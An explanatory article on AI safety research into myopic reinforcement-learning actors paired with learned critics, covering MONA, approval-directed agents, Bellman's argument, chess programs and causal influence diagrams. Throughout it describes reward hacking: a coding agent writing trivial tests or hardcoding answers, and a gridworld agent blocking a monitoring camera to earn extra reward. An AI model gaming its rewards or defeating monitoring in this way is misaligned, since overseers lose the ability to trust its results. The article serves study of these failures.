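# Myopic actors with learned critics: does far-sighted optimization move into the critic?

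## What are a myopic actor and a learned critic, and why combine them?

In reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning, a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts itself to take well-rewarded actions more often. Most such programs learn to pursue reward over many steps. Some AI safety researchers have proposed training them to pursue only the next step's reward, a property known as myopia, because a program that doesn't pursue later rewards has no reason to prepare a hidden plan for getting them. On a long task, though, such a program is of little use without a signal showing which steps help complete the task. A critic, which is a second, separately trained function, can provide that signal by estimating how good a state or an action is for the long run. The worry is that long-range planning, with its dangers, may reappear in the critic.

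### Rewards, returns and values

At each step the program, or agent, is in a state s, picks an action a and receives a reward r, after which the world moves to a new state s′. The rule by which it picks actions is its policy, and the component that carries the policy is the actor. An ordinary agent tries to maximize its expected return, the sum of present and future rewards:

Gₜ = rₜ + γrₜ₊₁ + γ²rₜ₊₂ + …

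The discount factor γ, a number from 0 to 1, determines how much weight later rewards get. In Kevin Murphy's overview *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), it represents the assumption that the interaction ends at the next step with probability 1 − γ. With γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 that arrives in 15 steps is worth 0.86 now. With γ = 0, only the immediate reward counts, and the agent is myopic.

The state value V(s) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s] is the expected return from state s if a given policy acts from then on. The action value Q(s, a) = E[Gₜ | sₜ = s, aₜ = a] is the expected return from taking action a once in state s and following the policy afterwards. The advantage A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s) is how much better the action is than what the policy would get on average from that state.

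Suppose a student can revise or watch a film on the evening before an exam. Revising has a reward of −1 and the film a reward of 2. Passing the exam the next day has a reward of 10, and the student's chance of passing is 90% after revising and 40% after the film. With γ = 0.9, revising has an action value of −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1 and the film 2 + 0.9 × 4 = 5.6. If the student's policy is to toss a coin, the evening has a state value of 6.35, the average of the two, and revising has an advantage of 0.75. With γ = 0, the action values are just the immediate rewards, −1 and 2, so a student who picks the higher-valued action watches the film.

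### Why short sight looked safe, and what it costs

The safety argument starts from reward hacking, which is behaviour that earns a high reward but that the designer would not want. *MONA* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper named after its method, Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval, distinguishes two kinds of reward hacking. In single-step reward hacking, one undesired action earns a high reward by itself, as when a chatbot agrees with whatever its user believes. Multi-step reward hacking needs at least two steps working together. For example, a coding agent that writes its own tests might first write correct but trivial tests and then write poor code that passes them.

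Designers mostly deal with reward hacking by noticing it and changing the reward. Long plans make hacking harder to notice, because early steps can spoil the evaluation of later ones and a long sequence of actions can lead to situations that no overseer has seen before. Myopic training instead removes the incentive for such plans. Ordinary training looks for the policy that maximizes the present reward plus the expected sum of later rewards, and myopic training drops the later rewards. Whatever the trivial tests earn at step two then has no influence on how training adjusts step one. The actor may still be able to think of the trick, but training never rewards it for setting the trick up.

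This removes a reason for multi-step hacking but doesn't make it impossible. Farquhar and colleagues point out that a model might still carry out such a hack because of a "character" it acquired in some other way. Myopia also doesn't address single-step hacks. Without any foresight, the same coding agent could write a program that recognises the expected test cases and prints the stored answers.

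Myopia becomes a problem on long tasks. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023) observe in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning* that most decision problems take a long time to complete, and that feedback tends to come late, with little indication of which action earned it. Matching outcomes to the earlier actions that caused them is called the credit assignment problem. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of a corridor of three cells, with a reward of 1 for stepping out of the last cell into the goal. With γ = 0, that final step has an action value of 1 and every other move has a value of 0, so a myopic agent has no basis for choosing a move in the first two cells. With γ = 0.9, the three moves towards the goal have values of 0.81, 0.9 and 1, so the agent can follow the increasing values to the goal. In a corridor of several hundred cells,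 a purely myopic actor would learn nothing in any cell but the last.

Values are the usual remedy. Pignatelli and colleagues describe a value as condensing statistics about the future into a property of the present. A myopic actor considers only its next score, but that is enough if the score is a value that already sums up the long run.

### How a critic learns

Outside toy problems nobody knows the true values, so the critic has to estimate them. The simplest way is to let the policy run to the end, add up the rewards, and shift the old estimate part of the way towards the result:

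V(s) ← V(s) + η[G − V(s)]

Here η is the learning rate. Suppose the critic estimates the value of the evening before the exam at 6, and η is 0.1. The student revises and passes, so the return is −1 + 0.9 × 10 = 8 and the estimate rises to 6.2. If the student had revised and failed, the return would have been −1 and the estimate would have dropped to 5.3. These swings average out over many exams, but they are large, and the critic can't learn anything until the results are in.

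Temporal-difference learning does not wait for the end. It moves V(s) towards r + γV(s′), the reward just received plus the critic's own discounted estimate for the next state. If the critic rates "exam morning, well prepared" at 9, the target is −1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7.1. The temporal-difference error is the gap between target and old estimate:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s) = 7.1 − 6 = 1.1

The estimate therefore goes up by a tenth of that, to 6.11, before the student has seen an exam question. This update to the evening's value is based on the morning's value, which was itself based on earlier exam results. Over many repetitions, information about distant rewards travels backwards one state at a time, so the critic ends up estimating the whole return even though each update spans a single step.

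*Taxonomy and Trends in Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Control Systems* (2025) describes the standard actor-critic arrangement, in which the actor chooses actions and the critic values them. The error that trains the critic also trains the actor. According to *A Human-Centered Data-Driven Planner-Actor-Critic Architecture via Logic Programming* (2019), a positive error suggests strengthening the tendency to take the action just taken, and a negative one suggests weakening it. Textbooks call such methods "model-free" because they don't learn to predict what the world will look like next. In *The Credit Assignment Problem*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski says he thinks this label obscures the fact that the critic still learns to predict one thing, expected value.

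### The critic as baseline and the critic as score

V appears twice in the temporal-difference error, in different roles. The subtracted V(s) is a baseline. It is the same whichever action the actor takes, so it cannot change which action is best. It only lets the learner judge whether a result was better or worse than usual. Demski compares learning without a baseline to a company that made 100K in a quarter and does not know whether to reward or punish its chief executive. The company pays out a fraction of the 100K regardless and relies on the errors cancelling over time. They do eventually cancel, so the main benefit of a good baseline is less noise in learning.

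The other term, γV(s′), depends on where the action leads, so it can change the ranking. The student's immediate rewards were −1 for revising and 2 for the film. Subtracting the baseline of 6.35 from both leaves the film ahead by the same margin. The discounted value of the following morning is 8.1 after revising and 3.6 after the film. Adding these values to the immediate rewards puts revising ahead by 7.1 to 5.6, although the student still only compares two numbers and picks the larger.

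A myopic actor that uses a critic only as a baseline stays just as short-sighted, however far-sighted the critic is. The concern that planning has moved into the critic applies only when the critic's estimate is part of the score the actor maximizes, or stands in for the future beyond a short lookahead. The term "actor-critic" covers both uses.

### Where the foresight can come from

One option is to use the critic as the training reward. The DDPG (deep deterministic policy gradient) algorithm, which Murphy covers in *Reinforcement Learning*, trains a critic for Q by temporal differences and adjusts the actor's parameters to raise the critic's score for the actor's chosen action. The designers can discard the critic after training, but its influence remains in the actor's learned behavior. DDPG's critic is co-trained, meaning that it keeps re-estimating values as the actor changes. A designer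 could instead use a frozen critic, which is fixed before the actor's training begins.

Alternatively, the system keeps using the critic while it acts. The actor proposes candidate actions, the critic scores them, and the system takes the one with the highest score. A change to the critic then changes behaviour with no retraining.

A third design adds a world model, a learned predictor of what happens after an action. The system simulates k steps ahead, adds up the predicted rewards, and lets the critic account for everything beyond the edge of the simulation:

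r₀ + γr₁ + … + γᵏ⁻¹rₖ₋₁ + γᵏV(sₖ)

For k = 1 this is r + γV(s′) again. For larger k the planner is not strictly myopic, but it searches only a few steps ahead and still relies on the critic to estimate the return after that.

The remaining source is approval, where an overseer forecasts how useful an action will be and gives that forecast as reward before anyone has seen the consequences. In MONA, the actor maximizes r_I + r_A, the immediate reward plus the approval. The overseer can be a person, a hand-written rule, a model of human ratings, another AI or a prediction market. Farquhar and colleagues rule out approval that depends on observing the action's outcome.

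A learned model of approval serves the actor just as a critic does, taking in an action and returning an estimate of its long-run worth. The approval model is trained to match an overseer's forecasts, while an outcome-trained critic is fitted to the rewards that followed, in the world or in simulation. This distinction can blur, as in one gridworld test where Farquhar and colleagues used as their approval signal the value function of a policy that already behaved as they wanted.

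### From approval-directed agents to MONA

The idea of training on approval goes back to *Approval directed agents*, written in 2014 by the alignment researcher Paul Christiano. He imagined an agent, Arthur, and a human overseer, Hugh. Arthur estimates how highly Hugh would rate each available action if Hugh considered it at length, and takes the action with the highest expected rating. Arthur has no goal of his own in the world. Christiano expected that careless ratings from Hugh would produce a lackadaisical agent, whereas an agent with a slightly wrong goal might work against its users and hide the fact.

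Christiano acknowledged that this approach limits Arthur, who makes a decision only if it looks good to both him and Hugh. The weaker of the two sets the limit, so an Arthur who plays chess will make the moves that Hugh thinks are good. Christiano hoped to raise that limit by giving Hugh more time, computers, assistants, help from earlier versions of Arthur and "the benefit of hindsight". Eleven years later, MONA rules out that hindsight, because an overseer who rates actions by how they turned out passes outcome information back into the reward.

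In between, other researchers worked on parts of the scheme. Farquhar and colleagues credit Knox and Stone with optimizing human feedback myopically as early as 2012, and cite later findings that such feedback often already contains foresight and that an advantage function can model it. They added a formal version of approval-based training aimed at multi-step reward hacking, and experiments comparing it with ordinary reinforcement learning. Christiano's limit still applies to their method. They doubt that it could have found move 37 of AlphaGo's second game against Lee Sedol, because no human overseer would have approved the move in advance. Top Go players at first took it for a blunder. An outcome-trained critic is tempting in such cases because it could learn that a move wins without anyone understanding why.

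### What the relocation claim says

People call these systems myopic in three senses. The first concerns the training objective, which is myopic if the adjustment to each action depends only on that step's score. A designer can check this by reading the training code. The second concerns the actor's internal reasoning, which may be far-sighted even when the training objective is myopic. Language models trained only to predict the next word fragment still produce coherent paragraphs, and an actor that has to predict a far-sighted overseer's rating may need to think about the far future to do it. Christiano thought the most important open question about his proposal was whether anyone could build an intelligent approval-directed agent without goal-directed reasoning appearing inside it. Richard Ngo raised a related doubt in 2020, in a dispute over whether myopic training is worth much.

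The third sense concerns the behaviour of the whole system, actor and critic together. If the critic works as intended, that behaviour is not myopic, so the student revises and the agent walks the length of the corridor. Designers add the critic to produce this far-sighted behaviour.

The relocation claim is about the gap between the first sense and the third. The actor's objective covers only one step, but the system's behaviour is optimized over many. According to the claim, this far-sightedness comes from the critic, and the risks of far-sighted optimization come with it. The coding agent shows how that could happen. If a critic learns from past episodes in which trivial tests led to high scores, it will rate trivial tests highly. A myopic actor will then write them for the rating alone, without having to plan the second step.

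An overseer can also supply foresight from outside the actor. If the overseer reads the same trivial tests and expects nothing good from them, the hack earns no reward. So one can accept that the foresight moves and still deny that the danger always moves with it. Farquhar and colleagues take roughly this position, and they focus on controlling how much of a system's foresight comes from optimization and how much from approval.

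## Can a one-step actor with a good critic act like a far-sighted planner?

The relocation claim assumes that a critic can give a one-step actor all the foresight of an ordinary reinforcement learner. A perfect critic can, and the proof goes back to Richard Bellman's work on step-by-step decisions in the 1950s. But a perfect critic is one that estimates future reward under the best possible policy, and real critics estimate it under some particular policy. That difference can decide whether the actor carries out a harmful plan.

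### Why one step is enough

Let V* and Q* be the state and action values under the best possible policy, so that V*(s) is the highest expected return that any policy can get from state s. Then

Q*(s, a) = r(s, a) + γE[V*(s′)]

A greedy actor picks the action with the highest Q* in each state and looks no further. To see that it does as well as any planner, compare it with an arbitrary policy. That policy's first action earns some reward and leads to a state s′, from which the policy can get at most V*(s′). No policy can therefore get more from a state than the highest Q* available there, which is the score of the greedy actor's choice. If that choice earns r₀ and leads to s₁, then

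V*(s₀) ≤ r₀ + γE[V*(s₁)]

The same inequality holds at s₁, so its right-hand side can replace V*(s₁), and so on down the line. After n replacements:

V*(s₀) ≤ E[r₀ + γr₁ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ₋₁] + γⁿE[V*(sₙ)]

The first part is what the greedy actor collects in n steps. The last term goes to zero as n grows if γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, or if the task ends. So the greedy actor's return is at least V*(s₀), and since V*(s₀) is the maximum, the two are equal.

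The argument holds only if the state contains everything that matters for the future and the last term vanishes. Chess programs have had trouble meeting both conditions.

Farquhar and colleagues apply Bellman's result to MONA. They prove that if the approval signal is the expected optimal value of the next state, an actor trained on the immediate reward plus this approval is optimal for the original task over its whole length. They call this an "existence proof" because it shows that a suitable approval signal exists but doesn't identify who could provide it.

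The theorem also defines "optimal" by the reward that the designers wrote down. If that reward favors a multi-step hack, the ideal approval, which is based on perfect foresight of that reward, favors the hack's first step, and the myopic actor carries out the hack just as an ordinary agent would.

Subtracting a baseline never changes which action is best, so the optimal advantage A*(s, a) = Q*(s, a) − V*(s) works equally well as a score. The best action in each state has an advantage of exactly 0, and every worse action has a negative one. An agent that adds up advantages over a long future can therefore get a total of at most 0, which it reaches by taking the best action at every step. An agent that looks only at the next advantage picks the same actions, so with this score the best behaviour is the same whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

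Designers may be using such a score without knowing it. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) examines reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare pairs of short stretches of behaviour and a program infers a reward function from their choices. Most work assumes that people prefer the stretch that collected more reward. The paper considers what happens if people instead prefer the stretch with less regret, meaning the one whose decisions were closer to optimal. The inferred "reward" then approximates the optimal advantage, and a system that maximizes it one step at a time is already acting on long-run estimates.

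### Every approval function is a long-run value

In the 2020 dispute over myopic training, Richard Ngo relied on a converse of Bellman's result. Take any approval function M(s, a), however the overseer arrived at it. Then define a reward:

R(s, a, s′) = M(s, a) − γ max M(s′, a′)

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available in the next state, and counts as 0 if the task has ended. Moving the last term to the other side and averaging over the possible next states gives

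M(s, a) = E[R(s, a, s′) + γ max M(s′, a′)]

This equation defines Q*, the optimal action values, for the reward R. When γ is below 1, only one bounded function can satisfy it. If two did, and the largest gap between them were D, the equation would limit the gap everywhere to γD, so D must be 0. M is therefore the Q* of R, and a far-sighted agent trained on R has the same best behaviour as a myopic agent trained on M.

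Suppose a tutor gives the student from the exam example an approval of 7 for revising and 5 for watching a film. The next morning, the tutor gives 9 for sitting the exam well prepared and 4 for sitting it badly prepared. With γ = 0.9, the equivalent reward for revising is 7 − 0.9 × 9 = −1.1, and for the film it is 5 − 0.9 × 4 = 1.4. Sitting the exam ends the task, so its rewards stay at 9 and 4. A far-sighted student who adds up the discounted rewards gets −1.1 + 0.9 × 9 = 7 for revising and 1.4 + 0.9 × 4 = 5 for the film, the same as the tutor's original approvals.

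The two training problems have the same solution, but the far-sighted student's is harder to learn. The conversion splits a finished judgement across two days, so the far-sighted student has to reconstruct it by working out which evening led to which exam result. The myopic student reads the 7 and the 5 directly.

The formula also requires the highest approval available in the next state, which is easy to find among thirty legal chess moves but hard to find among all the emails an agent could write. The construction also assumes that the agent's actions cannot alter M or R.

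A more basic limit is that the construction works for every M, including a table of random numbers. The reward it produces is assigned to particular actions in particular states, and may not resemble the simple goals, such as profit or points, that people usually worry about giving to a far-sighted agent. So the equivalence alone isn't enough to conclude that approval-trained agents are as dangerous as ordinary ones. Ngo's argument for that conclusion also depends on how a competent overseer would have to arrive at M.

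### Whose future the critic estimates

Suppose the critic is frozen and estimates V_π, the state values of some expert policy π. The actor picks the action with the highest Q_π, which is the action that would be best now if the expert took over straight afterwards.

Farquhar and colleagues prove that such an actor gets at least as much expected return as the expert in every state. The proof resembles Bellman's. The actor's choice a₀ has the highest score available, so it scores at least as well as the expert's own action, which is worth V_π(s₀):

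V_π(s₀) ≤ Q_π(s₀, a₀) = r₀ + γE[V_π(s₁)]

Applying the same inequality at s₁, s₂ and so on replaces the expert's future actions with the actor's, one step at a time, and the total never falls. Farquhar and colleagues call this a one-step improvement on the expert, and plain imitation a zero-step improvement.

The actor can beat the expert, but only by departing from it where a single different action, followed by the expert's usual behaviour, would lead to a better result. If the expert is a club player, the critic would undervalue a queen sacrifice that wins only after six exact moves that the club player wouldn't find. The actor would then pass over the sacrifice even if it could play all six moves.

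Designers can lift this limit by repeating the process. They estimate a new critic for the improved policy, let the actor choose greedily by the new scores, estimate another critic, and continue. This is policy iteration. In a task with a finite number of states and actions there are finitely many policies to try, and each round either raises the value of some state without lowering any other or leaves all values as they were. Once a round changes nothing, the critic satisfies

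V(s) = max over a of {r(s, a) + γE[V(s′)]}

and the policy is optimal. A co-trained critic such as DDPG's goes through an approximate version of this process, with the two halves of each round blurred together.

A single round of policy improvement can achieve a lot. *Topics in Reinforcement Learning*, a set of university course slides by Bertsekas and Li (2025), relates one-step lookahead to Newton's method, which solves an equation by following a tangent line to the point where it crosses zero. Here the equation is Bellman's, the critic provides the starting point, and the tangent leads to the improved policy's values. Newton's method often gets close to the answer in a few steps, so re-estimating the critic only two or three times may move it far from the expert it started with.

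### The blocked camera

In the gridworld test of MONA, an agent can push two boxes into a hole, but the designers want only one there. A camera watches the hole and ends the episode when it sees a box go in. Each box earns a reward of 1, and an agent can deliver both by first pushing one into the camera's line of sight. When an honest policy's values served as approval, the one-step actor delivered a single box as intended, while agents with a longer optimization horizon learned to block the camera. Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, confirmed the contrast from the experiment's released data. Ordinary reinforcement learning hacked the reward in 91.5% of cases, and MONA with the exact honest values did so in none.

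A two-state version makes the arithmetic visible. Every step costs 0.1, and γ is 1.

- In state A the camera works. "Deliver" earns 1 and ends the task. "Block camera" leads to state B.
- In state B something blocks the camera. "Deliver both" earns 2 and ends the task. "Unblock" leads back to A.

The honest policy delivers in A, which is worth 1 − 0.1 = 0.9. In B it unblocks the camera and then delivers, which is worth −0.1 + 0.9 = 0.8. The table shows the scores a one-step actor receives as the designers re-estimate the critic.

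| Policy whose future the critic estimates | V(A) | V(B) | Deliver (in A) | Block camera (in A) | Deliver both (in B) | Unblock (in B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest policy | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.7 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Actor after the first round | 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.8 |
| Actor after the second round | 1.8 | 1.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | 1.9 | 1.7 |

With the honest critic, the actor delivers in A, because blocking the camera scores only −0.1 + 0.8 = 0.7. The critic scores B as if an honest agent will take over there and undo the blocking, so blocking looks like a waste of two steps.

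The actor isn't honest in B, however. If placed there, it would deliver both boxes, raising the return from B from 0.8 to 1.9. This counts as an improvement under the theorem about improving on an expert, but the whole gain comes from a hack. If a passer-by or a random slip blocked the camera, the actor would exploit that at once. The frozen critic removes only the actor's reason to block the camera deliberately.

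The designers now re-estimate the critic on this new policy. State B is worth 1.9, because the current actor would deliver both boxes there. Blocking the camera in A scores −0.1 + 1.9 = 1.8, against 0.9 for delivering, so the actor blocks it. The actor still compares two numbers by the same rule and with the same rewards, and its behaviour changed only because V(B) rose from 0.8 to 1.9. A third round changes the value of A but no choices, so policy iteration has reached the optimal policy, which is the hack.

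Lengthening the lookahead has the same effect here without a new critic. Suppose the actor keeps the honest critic but considers two steps at a time. From A it can deliver for 0.9, block and then unblock for −0.1 − 0.1 + 0.9 = 0.7, or block and then deliver both for −0.1 + 1.9 = 1.8. The last option scores highest, so the actor blocks the camera. The low value the honest critic assigns to B no longer matters, because the lookahead now includes the reward that comes after B.

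More lookahead usually means more reward and more room for hacks, but Farquhar and colleagues give a counterexample in which a one-step agent earns the maximum return of 91 and a two-step agent earns −91. The agent chooses between a path with rewards of 1, −10 and 100 and a path with rewards of −1, 10 and −100. The one-step agent takes the first path because it leads by 1 to −1 after one step, and the two-step agent takes the second because it leads by 9 to −9 after two. For the same reason, a short horizon can't strictly rule out a long hack. If the first step of a hack happens to score well for some unrelated reason, a myopic agent will take it and may then be able to complete the rest. Farquhar and colleagues consider such accidents much less dangerous than a deliberate search for hacks.

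### What the re-estimation has to visit

The second round in the table assumes that the designers could find out B's value. But under the actor's own policy, every episode that starts in A ends there with a delivery. A critic that learns only from those episodes gets no data about B, so its estimate of B's value stays at 0.8 and the hack goes undiscovered.

The convergence proof for policy iteration assumes that each round evaluates every state. Designers can do that in a small simulated world, as Farquhar and colleagues did in the camera task by computing values for the whole grid. A system that learns from experience has to explore, which means sometimes taking actions that currently look worse.

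Very little exploration is enough for the actor to learn the hack. Say the actor picks at random in 5% of its decisions in A, so it blocks the camera in 2.5% of episodes, and delivers both boxes whenever it gets to B. With a learning rate of 0.1, the first visit moves V(B) from 0.8 to 0.91 and the second moves it to 1.009. Blocking the camera now scores 0.909 against 0.9 for delivering, so the actor switches to blocking, on average after about 80 episodes. This requires no planning, because two chance visits to B raise the critic's estimate enough to make blocking the higher-scoring action.

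Longer set-ups are much harder to find by chance. A hack that needed five specific slips in a row, each with a probability of 2.5%, would occur about once in 100 million attempts. But exploration doesn't have to be random. Farquhar and colleagues found that their language models tried multi-step hacks in the coding task under both ordinary and myopic training, and that only ordinary training reinforced them. A model that has already learned many tricks can give the critic evidence that random moves would almost never produce.

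### Chess without search

Board games provide the best large-scale evidence that one-step choices can produce far-sighted behaviour. In the early 1990s, Gerald Tesauro's backgammon program TD-Gammon used a network trained by temporal-difference learning to rate the position after each legal move, then played the move with the best rating. Researchers tried similar one-step methods on small Go boards. AlphaGo later also used a trained value network, but to rate positions at the end of a much deeper search.

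In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) tested how well a program could play chess using only a critic. They had Stockfish 16, then the strongest chess engine, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move in every position from 10 million human games. This produced about 15 billion action values, which would have taken a single processor more than 24 years to compute. They trained neural networks of up to 270 million parameters to predict these values from the position. To play, the program predicts a value for each legal move and picks the move with the highest value, without simulating any replies.

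The largest network reached a blitz rating of 2895 against people on the chess website Lichess and solved 95.4% of 10,000 puzzles. A solution counted only if every move was right. Memorization can't explain the result, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that has never occurred before, and only 1.33% of the puzzle positions appeared in the training data.

The same tournament shows how much playing strength an actor gains from a critic, and how much search then adds. Ruoss and colleagues also entered AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, and Leela Chess Zero, an open-source program built on the same ideas. Each has a policy network that proposes moves and a value network that rates positions. The tournament rated players on the Elo scale, where a 400-point lead predicts about 91% of the points in a match.

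| Program | Policy network alone | Value network alone | Both, with 400 search simulations |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1777 | 1992 | 2470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2292 | 2418 | 2858 |

Choosing moves with the value network beats choosing them with the policy network in both programs, by 215 and 126 points. *Implicit Search via Discrete Diffusion* (2025) also notes that even a depth-one search with a value network picks better moves than a policy model. Deeper search adds 478 and 440 points, though it could add nothing if the value networks were perfect. These gains roughly indicate how far the critics are from Q* and how much foresight still has to come from explicit planning.

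The program of Ruoss and colleagues also had trouble meeting both conditions of Bellman's argument. The first is that the state must contain everything that matters. Chess is drawn if the same position occurs three times, but the network's input is only the current position, so it can't detect that a repetition is coming. Ruoss and colleagues added a rule that sets a move's value to 50% if it would complete the repetition, but the program still couldn't plan ahead to avoid being forced into a repetition.

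The second condition is that the leftover term must vanish. In the training data, every forced checkmate counts as a 100% chance of winning, however many moves it takes. With no discount or penalty per step, delaying a win doesn't lower a move's score. In a completely won position, several moves may therefore share the top score, and the program can choose among them without getting closer to checkmate. Each move keeps the win available, but the program sometimes fails to take it and draws or even loses. In the camera example, the penalty of 0.1 per step prevents such delays. Ruoss and colleagues fixed the problem by letting Stockfish choose the move when the top five all scored above 99%. They suggest that the delays may help explain why the program's rating against other programs was only 2299, since people tend to resign lost games while programs play on.

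In 2024, Ruoss and colleagues concluded that a network could learn a remarkably good but imperfect approximation of Stockfish's search. Later that year, *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* trained a model on 54.3 billion chess action values, more than three times as many as Ruoss and colleagues used, and still combined it with search.

In the strongest recent networks that play without search, the foresight is in the actor. *Chessformer* (2026) describes a network of 191 million parameters that learned from Leela Chess Zero and chooses its moves directly. Its policy imitates the moves that a search explored most, so the program needs no critic during play. In *Beyond Search-Imitation*, Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026) put such networks at human master level. They avoid the word "grandmaster" because the ratings come from online blitz and games between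 programs, and nobody has tested these networks at classical time controls.

Miłosz and colleagues then trained the Chessformer network further with a method very close to a myopic actor with a co-trained critic. The network plays against itself. After each move, the training compares the critic's estimate for the new position with its estimate for the old one:

A(s, a) = (1 − v(s′)) − v(s)

Here v is the expected score for the player to move, with a win worth 1 and a draw 0.5. The subtraction from 1 accounts for the opponent moving next. This is the temporal-difference error again, without a discount and with no reward until the game ends. The actor's adjustment for a move depends only on that comparison, although the game may last another hundred moves. About two thousand training steps raised accuracy on a set of 100,000 puzzles from 93.9% to 94.9%. The best version gained about 17 Elo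 points (±8), but Miłosz and colleagues warn that picking the best of many versions probably inflates that figure.

Their results also show that exploration limits what the actor can learn from a critic. Training gives credit only to the moves the actor tries, so a move whose probability falls to zero can't recover, however good it is. Without a safeguard, self-play narrowed to a single line of opening moves, and the chance of playing out a full five-move checkmate fell to 7% of its original level. The usual remedy is a bonus for trying all legal moves. In one set of runs, a large bonus lowered the program's rating by 576 Elo points, because most legal moves in chess are bad.

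Miłosz and colleagues instead penalized the actor for abandoning moves that the original network rated as promising. This worked better, but it made what the actor could discover depend on the original network's probabilities. Training recovered winning moves that the network had ranked second or third, but none to which it had given a probability below about 5%. In theory, re-estimating the critic leads to the optimum, but in this experiment it led only to the best moves among those the actor still tried.

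### Same behaviour, different origins

Bellman's argument and its converse establish that a myopic actor and a far-sighted planner can have the same best behaviour, but not how a system comes to find it. The chess programs learned in very different ways. Ruoss and colleagues trained their critic to copy an existing engine's judgements. They point out that a network trained this way needs a strong teacher and is unlikely to outperform it by much, so it has little potential to develop unknown abilities quickly. AlphaZero's critic learned from the results of its own games, so it wasn't limited by a teacher's ability. If both programs play the same strong move, an observer can't tell from the move which kind of critic recommended it.

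The mathematics also doesn't establish who can check the result. In chess, a stronger engine can, but without one somebody has to look inside the network, which is slow work even for one move. Lin, Jin and colleagues (2026) did this in *Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* for a position in which White can give checkmate at once. The Leela network they studied gave the checkmate a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for a pawn capture. They suppressed internal features one at a time, measured how the probabilities changed, and traced the checkmate's low probability to the network giving too much weight to defence around a single pawn.

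In the two-state camera task, anyone can inspect the critic's estimate V(B). But a value of 1.9 means only that good returns followed from B. An overseer who doesn't know about the second box can't tell from this number whether the returns came from a clever plan or a blocked camera.

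## Does the actor still have an incentive to steer the future?

A one-step actor with a good critic can behave like a far-sighted planner. Whether it also has an incentive to steer the future depends on which later events can raise the score it is trained to maximize. In ordinary reinforcement learning, almost any later event can, but Farquhar and colleagues prove that in MONA only an action's immediate result and its approval can. Drawing the decision problem as a diagram reduces the proof to a few lines.

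### How to read an incentive off a diagram

A causal influence diagram consists of nodes joined by arrows that never form a loop. Square nodes are the agent's decisions, diamonds are utilities (the quantities it is trained to maximize), and round nodes are everything else. An arrow means that one thing can causally affect another, except that arrows into a decision show the information the agent has when it decides.

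Everitt, Carey and colleagues (2021), in *Agent Incentives*, use these diagrams to define a control incentive. Take an agent that is making its best decision, and imagine swapping in another decision, d, whose effects reach the world only through one variable, X. If the swap would change the agent's expected utility for some d, the agent has a control incentive on X:

E[U, with X as it would be under d] ≠ E[U]

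Their example is a system that recommends posts to a user and is trained to maximize clicks. Posts affect clicks both directly and by shifting the user's opinions. Suppose the system's best choice is a gardening post, which the user clicks 20% of the time. The rate might be 15% if the user saw the same post but held the opinions that an angry political post would have produced. Because the effect on opinions changes the click rate, the system has a control incentive on opinions.

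Everitt and colleagues prove that a diagram allows a control incentive on X if and only if a path of arrows leads from the decision through X to a utility. Without such a path, the incentive is absent whatever numbers are attached to the diagram. A path shows only that the incentive is possible, because the effect along it might be zero.

The test also suggests a fix. The designers can reward the system for the clicks that a separately trained model predicts based on the user's original opinions. The path from posts to utility then bypasses the user's changed opinions. The system may still change the user's opinions as a side effect, but doing so doesn't increase its reward.

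That click model acts as a critic, and the repair depends on its training data. If the designers train it on people whose opinions have already shifted because of what they read, the shift becomes part of the score. Everitt and colleagues therefore suggest predicting how many clicks each post would get if users saw it individually. Farquhar and colleagues regard this recommender as a special case of MONA in which approval is the only reward.

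### The theorem and what it covers

In MONA's diagram, an action aᵢ leads to a state sᵢ, which leads to an immediate reward, an approval and the next state, sᵢ₊₁. Unlike in the usual numbering, sᵢ is the state the action brings about. Theorem 3.1 of the MONA paper states that when a MONA agent takes action aᵢ, it has control incentives on sᵢ, the immediate reward and the approval, but on no later state or reward. An ordinary agent also has control incentives on all later states and rewards.

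For the ordinary agent, every later reward is a utility, and this path runs through every state on the way to it:

aᵢ → sᵢ → sᵢ₊₁ → … → sⱼ → rⱼ

The MONA agent's decision has only two utilities, so the only paths from its action to a utility are aᵢ → sᵢ → immediate reward and aᵢ → sᵢ → approval. The action still affects later states, but no arrow leads from those states to either utility.

This makes the actor indifferent to later states, which is weaker than making it protect them. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, draw the same distinction for recommenders. A system with no incentive to change people's preferences doesn't necessarily have an incentive to preserve them. Krueger et al. often prefer the indifferent system, because preferences also change for good reasons, such as sound arguments.

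Theorem 3.1 restricts which variables the actor has an incentive to influence, but not the values it may push them towards. In the two-state camera example, the blocked-camera state comes right after the action. Once the designers re-estimate the critic and it assigns that state a value of 1.9, the actor has a control incentive on exactly that state and blocks the camera. The theorem still holds for this actor. It can choose its first action without an incentive on the second box, because the critic's score for that action already includes the second box.

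The theorem and the relocation claim can both be true. The theorem shows that the actor gains nothing from consequences that the score leaves out, but the actor still has an incentive to take a harmful action if the critic rates it highly.

### How a retrained critic lets the future back in

The theorem assumes that no arrow runs from later states to the approval. If an overseer waited five steps to see how an action turned out before grading it, a path would run from the action through all five states to the approval, and the actor would have a control incentive on each state. Computing the approval from a simulated continuation of the episode creates a similar path.

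With a learned critic, the returning path is longer. Suppose a critic with parameters θ₁ scores today's action. The designers then refit the critic to what happened, and the new parameters θ₂ score tomorrow's action:

a₁ → s₁ → s₂ → observed rewards → θ₂ → score of a₂

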